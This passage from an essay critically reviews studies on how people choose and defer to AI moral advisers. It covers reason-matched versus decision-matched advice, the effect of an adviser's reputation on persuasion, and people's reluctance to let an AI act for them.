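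People can also agree with a recommendation but reject the reasons for it. For example, a friend might advise a woman to turn down a job to protect her reputation, when she wants to turn it down for her children's sake. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tried to separate agreement with a recommendation from agreement with its reasons. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas that each set two values against each other, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for a work presentation.

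Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma, and participants chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision. For somebody who values caring for others above achievement, the advisers would reply to the birthday dilemma as follows:

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows care for the friend | 31% |
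| Matches only the decision | Go to the party | Going strengthens one's reputation | 29% |
| Matches only the reasons | Stay at home | Not overextending oneself sustains the friendship | 40% |

Participants chose the adviser that matched only their reasons significantly more often than either of the others (p = 0.006 and p = 0.002). Park and colleagues suggest that people seeking advice may value an alternative to their preferred option if it appeals to values they share.

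A simpler explanation is that two of the three advisers recommended the same option, so anyone who wanted that recommendation had two advisers to choose from. If people ignored the reasons completely and wanted the option that the questionnaire predicted in 60% of cases, they would split those choices evenly between the first two advisers and give the third the remaining 40%. That split of 30%, 30% and 40% is almost exactly what the study found. How often people chose each of the two advisers that made the same recommendation for different reasons also did not differ significantly (p = 0.54), which suggests that the reasons had little influence.

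The researchers never asked participants what they would decide, so "matching the decision" means only matching the decision predicted from their values. Someone who values caring above achievement might still stay at home before an important presentation, and the third adviser would then be the only one that agreed with her. Asking participants for their decisions first would solve this problem. Adding a fourth adviser that matched neither the decision nor the reasons would also help, because two advisers would then give each recommendation.

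Although its title refers to reliance, the study measured which adviser people would choose, not whether they followed the advice. The values it compared, such as security and independence, have no direct connection with utilitarianism, so it can't show whether people accept utilitarian advice for non-utilitarian reasons. The same method could show this if two advisers both recommended diverting the gas, one because more people would survive and the other because the doctor has a duty to her six patients.

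### Following advice without trusting the adviser

The remaining possibility is that people defer to an adviser without trusting it or finding its reasons convincing. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this in three studies. The advice was altruistic or egoistic rather than utilitarian, so the results concern trust and influence in general.

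In the first study, 189 people considered six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the promised $200 or to a stranger for $300. They read advice written by ChatGPT, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a human with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read egoistic advice gave answers about 13 points more egoistic, on a 100-point scale, than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the supposed human adviser as more trustworthy overall, but the attribution made no significant difference to the advice's influence.

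The paper describes the two advisers as "equally" persuasive, but the data are too imprecise to show that. The estimated difference between their effects is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 13 points in one direction to 9 in the other. One adviser could therefore have been much more persuasive than the other without the study detecting it.

The second study is more convincing because it deliberately damaged the adviser's reputation. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma and then asked an AI their own questions, to which it gave either good or useless advice. For example, the useless version told someone with idle teammates to try daily interpretive dance. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless adviser at −33 and the good one at 38. Both versions then gave the same sensible advice about the original dilemma, and participants answered it again. The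 AI's earlier performance had no significant effect on how much its advice changed their answers.

Egoistic advice changed answers by 22 points on average and altruistic advice by 15, although people in the first study had rated egoistic advice much lower in quality and trusted its authors less. This resembles the puzzle of utilitarian advisers, who influence choices even though people distrust them. However, if most participants initially favored altruistic answers, egoistic advice simply had more room to move them.

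These two studies count against the idea that people defer to advice because they consider the source credible. Landes and colleagues conclude that people instead judge each response separately and defer if it seems good enough. Their evidence comes from the third study, in which good reasons made a recommendation no more persuasive than no reasons, while absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) likewise found no significant difference between the effects of advice with and without reasons, and concluded that ChatGPT's influence comes from the dilemma rather than from its ability to argue.

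This kind of deference fits the explanation that Holbrook's participants followed a robot's random advice as a shortcut. Wolff also describes moral advice as a way to reduce effort.

Giving reasons made no difference, but this doesn't prove that people deferred. Someone who reads only "sell the laptop to your uncle" can easily supply the reason, which is that she promised. The recommendation would then have made her think about the promise, so spelling it out would add little. To rule this out, researchers could use dilemmas where the best argument for an option is hard to guess. If a bare recommendation still worked as well as the full argument, deference would be a much better explanation.

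Utilitarian advice requires even less deference to the adviser. The advice to "save the five" includes the reason for following it, and most people already accept that more survivors are better, other things being equal. They can follow the advice because that reason persuades them, and still think less of an adviser who seems untroubled by the killing it involves.

### Asking an adviser and letting it act

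The advisers in the Kent and Regensburg studies only gave advice, so those studies did not test whether greater autonomy changes trust or reliance. Park and colleagues did vary the adviser's role. After the eight dilemmas, participants considered new tasks and chose which of the three advisers, if any, they would consult, allow to draft a message for their review, or allow to act for them.

Participants refused all three advisers in 12% of the choices about consulting, 27% about drafting and 38% about acting. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most informative because both used the same six tasks, including apologising to someone, allocating a charity donation and screening job candidates. Refusals rose by 26 percentage points from consulting to acting (95% confidence interval 20 to 32). The drafting tasks involved different situations, so the drafting figure may partly reflect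 those differences.

This is good evidence that people are less willing to hand over a decision than to ask for advice about it, at least in hypothetical cases. The study didn't measure trust in each role, so it doesn't show whether people trust a more autonomous adviser less. A person may think an AI would write an excellent apology and still believe that she ought to apologise herself. People refused to let an adviser act about as often for personal messages (37%) as for tasks affecting other people (40%), so concern about harming others doesn't seem to be the main reason.
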